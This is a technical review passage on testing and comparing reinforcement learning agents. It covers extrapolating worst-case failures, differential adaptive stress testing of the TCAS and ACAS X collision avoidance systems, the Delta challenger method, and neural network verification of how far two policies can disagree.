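Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When the behaviour was giving specific instructions for making a dangerous substance, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also used forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more effective harmful query for a given budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Such forecasts can therefore help someone choose between agents when the difference is large, but are not much help when it is small.

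In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that this method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst results later. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they examined.

Schwarzer and Niekum also built a grid world that breaks the second assumption. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three on average. They then trained the agent itself to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to earn more reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. When they also used the training results to correct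 the forecasts, the factors rose to 52 and 26, respectively. But the training included the rare layouts, so someone had to know that such layouts existed.

For C and D, a developer could record how close each car comes to a pedestrian in every episode, then extrapolate to the closest approach in a million episodes. This would work reasonably well if the worst cases were more extreme versions of those in the test, such as people crossing a little later or a little faster. But if everyone in the test crosses in plain view, the forecast will be the same for both cars.

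## Searching for cases where only one agent fails

If car D fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, but no pedestrian does this in a test, extrapolating from the results won't reveal the failure. A search can reveal it if the simulator can produce such a pedestrian. In a search, a program chooses the events that the simulator would otherwise generate at random, and looks for a trip on which D fails and C does not.

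Software engineers use a similar idea called differential testing. They give several versions of a program the same inputs and treat any difference in the outputs as a possible bug. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes that this suits autonomous systems that developers keep revising, because it directly shows what an update changed. The hard part is choosing the inputs, because two good agents both succeed in almost every situation.

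*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to search for these inputs, called differential adaptive stress testing (DAST). It extends adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely way for a single system to fail. Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Developers learn more from failures that don't depend on such unlikely events.

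### Two simulators, one set of random numbers

DAST runs two copies of a simulator side by side. One contains the system under test, such as car D, and the other contains a baseline, such as car C. The simulators are otherwise identical.

A simulator gets its random events from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. At each step, DAST picks a seed and gives it to both simulators, so the same pedestrians appear in both for as long as the two cars behave identically. Each car drives its own trip from start to finish, with neither as the leader, so the comparison can include a tyre that bursts 200 steps after the cars first act differently.

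Controlling the seeds also lets DAST work without access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues received their aircraft systems as compiled programs whose state they could neither read nor save, so DAST returns to an earlier point in a run by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. It doesn't need Q-values either. After each step, the simulator only has to output how likely the random events were, whether a failure occurred, and how close the system came to one.

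Luck can still affect the comparison when both cars share seeds. Once C is waiting beside the van and D has driven on, the next seed might produce a cyclist in D's path but not in C's. The search tends to pick out such cases because it looks for runs that go badly for D and well for C. A developer should therefore rerun both cars many times with new seeds from the point where they first acted differently.

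### Rewarding a failure in only one simulator

The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The searching agent's actions are the seeds, and its total reward for a run is the sum of five terms:

- plus R if the system under test fails
- minus its miss distance if it finishes without failing
- minus R if the baseline fails
- plus the baseline's miss distance if it finishes without failing
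- plus, at every step, the logarithm of the likelihood of the random events in each simulator

R is a large constant that the developer chooses. The miss distance measures how close a system came to failing, such as the shortest distance between the car and a pedestrian. If R is 1,000 and we measure distances in metres, the first four terms add up like this:

| Outcome | D's terms | C's terms | Sum |
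|---|---|---|---|
| Only D hits the pedestrian, C stops 3 m away | +1,000 | +3 | 1,003 |
| Neither hits the pedestrian, D passes at 1 m and C at 3 m | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Both hit the pedestrian | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Only C hits the pedestrian, D passes at 1 m | −1 | −1,000 | −1,001 |

The miss distances guide the search before it has found any failures. If D passes a pedestrian at 5 metres on one run and at 1 metre on another, the second run is a better place to look for a collision.

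The last term favours likely runs, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a walk with probability 0.001 and at a sprint with probability 0.00001. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −11.5. Each counts once for each of the two simulators, so the totals are −13.8 and −23.0. If everything else is equal, the run without the sprint scores higher.

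However, the fourth term can interfere with this. If C stops 3 metres from the first pedestrian and 20 metres from the sprinter, the total rewards are 1,003 − 13.8 = 989.2 and 1,020 − 23.0 = 997.0. The sprinter now scores higher, despite being 100 times less likely, because C stayed further away. The effect could be much larger with aircraft. If we measure miss distances in feet, an extra 28 feet in the baseline's simulator makes up for events a million times less likely in both simulators. DAST may therefore return a failure that is much less likely than the most likely one. Capping the baseline's miss distance once the baseline is safely clear would fix most of this.

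### How the tree search works

DAST chooses seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree stands for the sequence of seeds used so far. A single run goes like this:

1. The program starts at the root of the tree, which is the initial situation. At each point, it either draws a new random seed or reuses one that it has tried there before.
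2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It uses random seeds for the rest of the run.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average result of each seed it chose inside the tree. If the run is the best so far, the program saves its seeds.

Seed numbers are arbitrary, so seed 8 is no more similar to seed 7 than any other seed is. The program can learn only that a particular seed led to good results at a particular point, and it has to try the same seed repeatedly to learn this. It therefore limits how many seeds it tries at each point. After N visits to a point, it draws a new seed only if it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

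Otherwise, it reuses the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average result after choosing this seed, n is how many times the program has chosen it at this point, and c controls how much the program explores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose the program has visited a point 100 times. One seed has an average of −300 after 40 tries, and another has −320 after 4 tries. Their scores are −300 + 34 = −266 and −320 + 107 = −213, so the program tries the second seed again. Its average is slightly worse, but much less certain because it comes from only 4 tries.

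After 3,000 runs, the rule allows about 450 seeds for the first step alone, or fewer than seven visits per seed on average. The tree is detailed only along a few promising paths, so most runs finish with random seeds. More runs bring the search closer to the best possible result, but any fixed number of runs can still miss a failure.

### Two collision avoidance systems

Lee and colleagues used DAST to compare TCAS and ACAS X, two systems that tell airline pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Both issue vertical instructions, called resolution advisories, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the two differ mainly in how engineers designed them.

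TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at constant speed and checks whether they will come too close. If so, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave the larger vertical gap, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough room. Many other rules cover special cases, so small changes can have effects that are hard to predict.

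ACAS X is instead based on a Markov decision process. The state consists of the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. A computer worked backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected total reward of every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X looks up these values, averages them over the states the aircraft might be in, and picks the advisory with the highest average.

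The table in ACAS X therefore contains Q-values, although they are computed from a model of the airspace and not learned by trial and error. TCAS is also a policy, but it has no Q-values, so the Disagreements algorithm could not rank differences between the two systems. DAST can compare them because it uses only what happens to the aircraft.

ACAS X is safer than TCAS on average. Lee and colleagues cite a study of about six million simulated encounters. Near collisions, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, occurred in 1.744 of every 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 2.179 with TCAS. In another set of simulations, ACAS X also issued 52% fewer alerts.

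If all six million encounters counted equally, ACAS X would have had about 1,040 near collisions and TCAS about 1,300. These totals don't show how often ACAS X fails where TCAS would have succeeded. That number could be anywhere from zero, if ACAS X prevented 260 of the TCAS near collisions and caused no new ones, to 1,040, if the two systems never failed in the same encounter.

### What the search found

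Lee and colleagues drew 2,700 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic. In each simulator, both aircraft carried the same system. The seeds controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. Pilots complied fully with a first advisory after exactly five seconds, and with later changes after exactly three. DAST made 3,000 runs of up to 50 seconds from each starting situation and returned the ten with the highest rewards. The researchers then swapped the systems and repeated the search.

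| System under test | Baseline | Paths returned | Paths where only the tested system failed | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one of the encounters where only ACAS X failed, the first aircraft flies roughly straight and level. The second is climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and turning in a way that brings the two together sooner. ACAS X advises the second aircraft to level off, but it climbs another 400 feet in the five seconds before the pilot responds. Levelling off takes about ten more seconds and another 400 feet, if the pilot uses the quarter of g expected for an ordinary climb or descent advisory. The advisory comes too late, and the aircraft have a near collision 45 seconds into the encounter. TCAS avoids it by advising both pilots earlier.

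Lee and colleagues attribute failures of this kind partly to a deliberate choice to have ACAS X alert later than TCAS. The delay is meant to avoid unnecessary alerts, but it leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast. Giving the alert penalty less weight might produce a system that passes this encounter but interrupts pilots more often. The disagreement is therefore partly about preference, even though anyone would consider the outcome a failure.

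In one encounter where only TCAS failed, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issues its first advisories just as one aircraft crosses the other's altitude, so following them brings the aircraft closer together vertically. TCAS then reverses its advice, but the pilots need three seconds to respond. By then the aircraft have crossed again, so the reversed advice is also wrong. They cross a third time and have a near collision after 40 seconds. ACAS X issues its advisories slightly earlier and doesn't change them. Lee and colleagues suspect that its better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed helped.

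These explanations would be hard to get from the average rates, so someone has to read the paths. After examining the ACAS X failures, the researchers judged that all of them were rare in real operations, and in one case it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulator also omits important factors, such as sensor noise and the early warnings that make pilots more cautious.

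### Why the counts are not failure rates

TCAS had 39 failing paths and ACAS X had 28. Lee and colleagues find this reassuring because random sampling also shows that ACAS X is safer. The agreement is weak evidence, because the program chose the random events to cause failures and each path counts once, however likely or unlikely its events are.

The paths are not independent either. DAST can return up to ten from one starting situation, and several may be small variations on the same encounter, so it is better to count starting situations. If the search were equally likely to find either kind of failure, at least 22 of the 32 starting situations would fall on the TCAS side only 2.5% of the time. This shows only that TCAS failures were easier to find from more starting situations. The other starting situations may also lead to failures that the search missed.

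The likelihood that DAST reports for each path can't be used to turn the counts into rates, because it is a probability density. It is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the climbing aircraft and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the three crossings, but the first figure does not mean that 1 encounter in 3,700 goes this way. Calculating a rate would require adding up the probabilities of all similar paths, including those that the search never tried.

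Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling on an earlier version of ACAS X, using 100 starting situations and giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as it got more time, while random sampling found none. In a separate experiment with 2,000 runs per situation, tree search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations.

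This comparison tested only the search for failures in a single system, so it doesn't show how much better DAST is at finding differences. The closest alternative to DAST is a simpler method that the paper describes but does not test. It searches for ACAS X failures alone, replays each one with TCAS, and keeps those where TCAS succeeds. DAST should do better when TCAS also fails in most of the cases where ACAS X fails, because its search can avoid those cases.

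Random sampling also compares better with DAST when more simulations can be run. DAST used 2,700 × 3,000 = 8.1 million paired runs in each direction, more than the six million encounters used to estimate the average rates. A developer who had saved those encounters could replay the roughly 1,040 ACAS X near collisions with TCAS and count how many no longer occur, which would give an actual rate for failures that only ACAS X has. DAST is more useful when failures are too rare for such a sample, or when the developer wants to know what can go wrong from a particular starting situation.

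### Where ACAS X stands now

Lee and colleagues tested a development version of ACAS X, and their results contributed to its certification. RTCA, a US body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also approved the standards for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, but US rules still require only TCAS on large aircraft.

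A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, led to calls for a faster change from TCAS to ACAS Xa. The airliner's TCAS warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a simulation of the accident in which ACAS Xa gave this warning 8 seconds earlier. Neither system would have told the pilots to climb or descend, because both switch off such advisories close to the ground, so the two policies differ here only in when they warn.

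In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must currently carry TCAS. The FAA's reply, published in May, did not commit to this, and The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that widespread use could be years away.

### Training a challenger from an agent's own tests

DAST needs a second system that can succeed where the first one fails. Aviation had one, but a developer with a single trained agent may not, and training another from scratch can take weeks. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Delta that builds the second agent from the test records of the first.

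Delta begins with a safety test. A program called CureFuzz runs the agent from many starting states, makes small changes to the most interesting ones, and looks for crashes and other failures. It continues for two hours and records every state, action and reward. Delta then uses these records to train a second agent, the challenger, without any further runs in the simulator. He and colleagues tried three training methods:

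- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) learns Q-values but chooses only actions similar to the recorded ones.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also learns Q-values, but lowers them for actions that are rare in the records.

According to He and colleagues, a challenger trained only on another agent's behaviour can outperform that agent by combining good parts of different runs. Suppose a car has to get up a hill and loses a point for every step. The original agent pushes left first from one starting position and needs 130 steps, but from slightly further right it pushes right first and needs 110. A challenger that learns to push right from both positions might save 20 steps from the first one.

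The last stage looks for starting states from which the challenger earns a higher total reward than the agent. Delta keeps a collection of starting states, picks one, changes it slightly, and runs both agents from the result. It picks states with a higher "energy" more often:

energy = α × novelty + β × e^(challenger's return − agent's return) + λ × (1 − overlap)

Novelty is high if the agent's run passes through unfamiliar states. To measure it, one neural network learns to imitate another whose parameters are random and fixed. The first network imitates poorly in states unlike those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. Overlap is the share of regions on the agent's path that the challenger also visits. The Greek letters are weights.

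The middle term depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, as does the confidence threshold in the lane-merging study. If the challenger leads by 2 points from one state and by 10 from another, the terms are 7.4 and 22,026. If that term dominates the energy, Delta picks the second state about 3,000 times as often. A lead of 1,000 points, which is possible in two of the tasks below, would make the term too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program presumably rescales or caps it.

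### What the challengers found

He and colleagues tested agents on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging a two-part pendulum, and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot move forward. The agents succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, with a two-hour search each time. BCQ challengers found the most cases in every task, with these average results:

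| Task | Agent's average return | Challenger's average return | Starting states where the challenger did better | Separate regions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

In Acrobot, the pendulum task, the challenger was slightly worse than the agent on average but still beat it from 5,450 starting states. Some wins like this are to be expected, because two different agents that are equally good on average will usually each do better from some starting states. The experiments also counted any lead, however small. In the hill-climbing task, for example, reaching the top in 129 steps instead of 130 counted as a win.

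Each case proves that the agent could have done better from that state, because these tasks have no random events. But the number of cases is a poor measure of how good the agent is, and it depends on how one counts. The 3,752 MountainCar cases came from only 58 small regions of starting states. When He and colleagues grouped the agent's runs by similarity, they found three or four patterns of behaviour, so a developer could watch one example of each. For the two-legged robot, even the broadest grouping left about 445 patterns, so someone would still have to rank them.

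Delta found 34% to 92% more cases than the best of three other testing programs using the same challenger. Those programs look for crashes rather than differences in reward, so the comparison favours Delta. A comparison with randomly chosen starting states would show more clearly how much the search adds.

The researchers also tried a version of the one-legged robot task with random gusts of wind. They ran both agents five times from each starting state and counted a case only if a statistical test gave p < 0.05. Delta reported 88 cases on average. With five runs each, this test gives a false alarm in up to 4.8% of states where the agents are equally good. If Delta had tried 1,800 such states, it could have reported about 86 by chance. The paper doesn't give the number of states tried, so we can't tell how many of the 88 are real.

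He and colleagues then used the challenger's better runs to retrain the original agents. Average returns rose in all five tasks, by 12% for the two-legged robot. In the pole and hill tasks, CQL challengers trained directly on the safety records had already done almost as well as the retrained agents, so the search may have added little there. The researchers also checked the agents' safety in two ways, first on the starting states that had caused failures before, and then with a new CureFuzz search:

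| Task | Failures before retraining | Same starting states after retraining | Failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

Retraining clearly helped, but repeating the old tests overstates the improvement. For the two-legged robot, failures fell by 98% on the old starting states but by only 58% in the new search. A developer who updates an agent should therefore search again instead of only checking that the known failures are gone.

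### When the challenger finds nothing

A challenger can fail to beat an agent that is far from optimal, because the challenger learns only from what the agent did. He and colleagues go too far when they say that such a failure confirms that the agent is already close to optimal. Suppose a car stays behind the lorry in every recorded run. The records contain no evidence about overtaking, and BCQ is designed to avoid actions that the records don't contain. The challenger then follows the lorry too, and Delta finds no difference even if overtaking would be safe and much faster.

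He and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem among the threats to their results. If the safety test explores some region poorly, the challenger may be weak there and miss real flaws, so they describe the number of cases as a lower bound. They advise using Delta only after thorough safety testing. But thorough testing of starting states may not help with the lorry, because the agent may stay in its lane in all of them.

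The challenger also learns from the same rewards as the agent, so Delta can't reveal what those rewards leave out, such as driving direction, which had zero weight in NAVSIM's score. An independently designed system can reveal such flaws if people judge the outcomes by a separate standard, such as the near collisions that Lee and colleagues used.

Finding nothing is therefore evidence that the agent can't easily do better by recombining its own behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the challenger and the search are. A developer can test them by deliberately weakening a copy of the agent and running the whole procedure on it. For example, they could make the copy worse at detecting oncoming cars, as Amitai and Amir did with one of their Frogger agents. If Delta finds no improvement for the copy either, then finding none for the original is little evidence that the original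 can't easily do better.

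## Proving how far two policies can differ

A search that finds no difference between two agents may simply have missed it. If the agents are small neural networks, a program called a verifier can settle the question by proving that their outputs never differ by more than a certain amount, for any input in a chosen range. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, used such proofs to choose among agents that had all done well in training but might fail in new conditions. (This is Guy Amir, not the Amir who worked on HIGHLIGHTS and Disagreements.)

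### What a verifier answers

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") with an input that meets both conditions, or UNSAT if no such input exists. Developers usually describe the behaviour they don't want. For example, the input condition might be a pedestrian 5 to 20 metres ahead and a speed of 30 to 50 km/h, and the output condition might be a braking force below 10%. UNSAT then proves that the car always brakes with at least 10% force within those ranges. If the result is SAT, the verifier might return a pedestrian at 7.3 metres and a speed of 41 km/h as an input for which the braking force is below 10%.

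These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't try them one by one. Instead, it uses the structure of the networks. Each of their hidden neurons computes max(x, 0), so it either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Once we fix which of the two every neuron does, each network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether linear functions meet the conditions. Together, two networks with 48 hidden neurons each have 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The verifier can rule out many of them at once, for instance by showing that a neuron's input stays positive over the whole range, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

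### The largest disagreement between two networks

To compare two agents, Amir and colleagues join their networks into one that feeds the same input to both and outputs both actions. The verifier can then look for an input on which the two actions differ by at least some amount α. The largest difference over the whole input domain is called the pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT):

PDT(N₁, N₂) = largest value of d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) over all inputs x in the domain

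N₁ and N₂ are the two networks, and d is a measure of distance, such as the absolute difference between two steering angles.

A verifier answers only SAT or UNSAT, so the program finds the PDT by binary search. Suppose one network outputs x and the other outputs max(x, 0). They agree on every input from 0 to 1, so a million samples from that range would show no difference. Now let the domain run from −10 to 10, and suppose we know that the difference can't exceed 16. The program halves the remaining range with each query:

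| Do the outputs ever differ by at least ... | Answer | Range left for the PDT |
|---|---|---|
| 8? | SAT, for example at x = −9 | 8 to 16 |
| 12? | UNSAT | 8 to 12 |
| 10? | SAT, at x = −10 | 10 to 12 |
| 11? | UNSAT | 10 to 11 |

The search stops when the range is narrow enough, which here means a width of 1.

Random samples from the full domain would also have revealed this difference, since the networks disagree on half of it. A proof is more valuable when the difference is confined to a tiny region. Suppose two networks output 0 everywhere, except that the second one's output rises to 10 and falls back to 0 between x = 3 and x = 3.001. If we draw a thousand random samples from −10 to 10, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one lands in that interval, but a verifier will find the spike.

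Each SAT answer includes a concrete input, such as a set of speeds and distances for a driving agent. Amir and colleagues use only the size of the disagreement, but a developer could load the input into a simulator and watch each agent drive on from that state. This would give Disagreements a starting point that ordinary runs might never reach.

### Removing the agents that disagree most

You can't tell from a large PDT which of the two agents is wrong. To find out, Amir and colleagues compare each agent with a group of agents, assuming that good agents resemble one another while each bad agent fails in its own way. They call this assumption the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, which is about happy and unhappy families.

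An agent's disagreement score is its average PDT with the other agents in the group. Suppose four agents have these PDTs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 3 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 11 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 11 | – |

The scores are 4.7 for A, 5 for B, 5.7 for C and 10 for D. The program removes the highest-scoring quarter of the group, which is D, and recalculates the scores. A and B now score 2.5 and C scores 3. The program repeats this until the remaining scores are nearly equal or it reaches a set number of rounds.

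The researchers also tried two other removal rules. One sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbours, and removes every agent above it. The other uses whichever of the first two rules removes more agents in that round.

### Sixteen agents in unfamiliar conditions

Amir and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For each task, they selected 16 agents that had done well in training and differed only in the random seed. They then defined a domain of unfamiliar inputs, ran the removal procedure, and checked the result by simulating all 16 agents in new conditions:

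- In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, the agents trained on a platform that ran from −2.4 to 2.4. The new domain covered positions out to 10 on either side.
- In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, the car started further away in the new conditions, moving in the wrong direction, and had to climb higher.
- Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In training, it started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link. In the new conditions, it started at up to 8 times the capacity, so the link lost far more data.

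| Task | Agents that did well in the new conditions | Agents kept | Good agents among those kept | Chance of keeping only good agents at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 5 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 6.3% |

The method removed all 11 poor Cartpole agents and all 9 poor Aurora agents. It also removed some good ones, which is acceptable if the developer needs only one agent. The strongest evidence for the method is that the first four Aurora agents it removed were the four worst of the 16. Choosing four agents at random would have a 1 in 1,820 chance of picking those four.

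The Mountain Car result is weaker evidence because most of the agents were good to begin with, so the researchers also tried smaller groups with fewer good agents. In groups of two good and four bad agents, picking one at random gives a 33% chance of a good one. Picking from the agents left after the removal raised this to 54% with the quarter rule and 63% with the largest-gap rule, but a developer would still often end up with a bad agent.

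The Cartpole agents output a push to the right (positive) or to the left (negative), and the distance measure for this task considers only states in which both agents push the same way. It finds the largest difference among pushes to the right and the largest among pushes to the left, then keeps the smaller of the two. This excludes states in which one agent pushes the cart off the edge of the platform and the other pushes it back, even though the paper justifies the measure by pointing out that good and bad agents may push in opposite directions near an edge. The method may have worked because agents that differ in direction in some states also differ in strength in others.

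A developer who can simulate the new conditions doesn't need this method. The researchers identified the good Cartpole agents by running all 16 in 20,000 new episodes, and a developer could do the same and keep the best one. The method is useful when someone knows the range of inputs an agent may receive but can't simulate them or measure the reward. Aurora is a realistic example because no simulator reproduces every condition on the internet.

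### Can a cheaper search replace the proof?

Gradient search is much faster than verification. It starts from one input, calculates which small change would most increase the difference between the two outputs, makes that change, and may repeat this many times. It can stop at an input where every small change makes the difference smaller, even if a much larger difference exists elsewhere. In the example with the spike, it has no gradient to follow unless it starts inside the spike, because the difference is 0 everywhere else.

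Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with gradient search and compared the results for all 120 pairs of agents in each group. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, the longer journal version, give these figures, which include a second group of Aurora agents with longer training episodes:

| Task | Search | Same PDT as the verifier | PDT too low | Failed | Removal rules that left only good agents |
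|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short episodes | One step | 70 | 50 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Aurora, short episodes | Many steps | 104 | 16 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Aurora, long episodes | One step | 111 | 9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Mountain Car | Many steps | 38 | 35 | 47 | 0 of 3 |
| Cartpole | Many steps | 56 | 61 | 3 | 0 of 3 |

Gradient search often underestimated the largest disagreement, but for Aurora it was usually good enough to choose the right agents. It did worst on the two tasks with the more complicated distance measure, where it also had to make both agents push the same way. The published description suggests that the search started from the middle of the domain, so starting from many random inputs might have reduced the underestimate.

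The journal version also tested random sampling, with 1,000 inputs per task. On Cartpole, sampling selected the same three agents as the verifier under the quarter rule, and only good agents under the other two rules, so the ranking can still work with fairly rough estimates of the PDT. But in Mountain Car and the first Aurora group, some of the removal rules left bad agents in the selection. A guarantee about two particular agents requires the verifier, because neither sampling nor gradient search can prove that no larger difference exists.

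### When bad agents agree and good ones don't

Good agents tended to disagree with each other less than bad agents did in these experiments, consistent with the Karenina hypothesis. Amir and colleagues compared average PDTs among the agents the method had removed. On Cartpole, the average was 4 for pairs of good agents and 8.4 for pairs of bad ones. In the first Aurora group, the averages were 20.7 and 26.2, a much smaller relative difference. This test was fairly demanding because it excluded the good agents that agreed most, which the method had kept.

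The method can fail if several agents make the same mistake. Suppose three cars drive on when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and a fourth brakes. The three differ from one another by at most 1, and each differs from the fourth by 8. The three bad cars score at most (1 + 1 + 8) / 3 = 3.3 and the good one scores 8, so the method removes the only car that brakes. The Cartpole result shows that the method can work when most agents are bad, but only if they are bad in different ways. Agents trained on the same task with the same rewards are likely to share mistakes. If none of them encountered such a pedestrian in training, or if the reward didn't depend on the direction of travel, changing the random seed won't prevent shared mistakes.

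The method can also remove good agents because they use a different strategy. If ten cars safely stay behind a lorry and six safely overtake it, the six will have higher scores and the method will remove them first. The journal version acknowledges that the approach assumes a single solution. This makes it unsuitable for a buyer who legitimately prefers faster driving. That buyer could instead use the same PDTs to find the two competent agents that disagree most, then watch both.

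### What the worst input leaves open

The input on which two policies disagree most may never occur in practice. Aurora's inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. One measures how fast the delay on the link is changing, and another compares the current delay with the lowest so far. The domain sets a separate range for each number, so it includes histories in which the delay rises at every step according to the first statistic but falls according to the second. The verifier may return such an input even though a real link is very unlikely to produce it.

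The PDT is then a valid upper limit on how much the agents can disagree in practice, but it may be far too high. A developer can add conditions that rule out impossible combinations, or combine the proof with sampling. If the verifier proves that two cars' steering never differs by more than 10 degrees, and the largest difference in simulated trips is 3 degrees, then the largest difference on reachable inputs is between 3 and 10 degrees.

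A proof also applies only to inputs within the domain. The researchers took some of their ranges from simulations of the trained agents, so unusual conditions could fall outside them. A domain is hard to define for an agent that takes camera images as input, since nobody can describe "a pedestrian behind a van" as a range of values for each pixel.

Even a reachable disagreement may not matter, because the PDT compares single actions, not their outcomes. The two cars that overtook a van on opposite sides would have a large PDT, although they ended up in the same place. Small differences can matter more. If two cars' accelerations differ by 0.1 metres per second squared for ten seconds, the cars end up 5 metres apart (½ × 0.1 × 10²), which could decide whether one hits a pedestrian. Once the cars are in different places, they receive different inputs, so a limit on how differently they respond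 to the same input no longer applies directly. Proving where the cars end up would require a mathematical model of the road and a copy of both networks for every step.

When agents choose from a list of actions, a tiny difference in Q-values can change which action they choose. Suppose one agent's Q-values are 5.00 for staying and 4.99 for overtaking, and another's are 4.99 and 5.00. No Q-value differs by more than 0.01, but the agents choose different actions. A proof that no Q-value differs by more than ε between two agents is still useful, because it shows that they can choose different actions only in states where each agent's best two Q-values are within 2ε of each other. With an ε of 0.01, both agents would rate their best two actions almost equally wherever they disagreed.

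### How large can the networks be?

The Cartpole and Aurora agents had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons, so a Cartpole agent has about 700 adjustable numbers and an Aurora agent about 1,500. Even so, the Cartpole comparison took 48,000 queries. Some may have run for hours, since the journal version reports only that all of them finished within 12 hours. Of the 24,000 Aurora queries, 12 ran out of time. Some of this computation was avoidable. The Cartpole comparison used 400 queries per pair, while a binary search from 0 to 100 needs only 7, or 28 for both sides of the platform and both directions of push. The researchers may have tested every threshold separately, which is easy to spread over many computers.

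Verification is easier when one network is a modified copy of the other. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, present a tool called VeryDiff that follows the difference between two networks from layer to layer. Suppose the old network multiplies its input by 1.00 and the new one by 1.01, and the input lies between −10 and 10. If we calculate the range of each output separately, we get −10 to 10 and −10.1 to 10.1, which would allow a difference of 20.1. Following the difference itself gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. In general, if the two networks' values before a multiplication are x and y, and their weights are w₁ and w₂, then

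new difference = w₁ × (x − y) + (w₁ − w₂) × y

Both terms stay small if the networks start from the same input and have similar weights.

Teuber and colleagues compared networks with pruned versions, which have some connections or neurons removed to make them faster. For aircraft collision avoidance networks, VeryDiff proved that the outputs stayed within a set distance in 150 cases, while a leading general verifier did so in 121. VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast on the cases both could solve. For networks that read handwritten digits, it proved 352 cases and the general verifier proved 175. But the general verifier found more inputs on which the digit networks differed too much (110 compared with 62), so it may be the better choice for finding an example.

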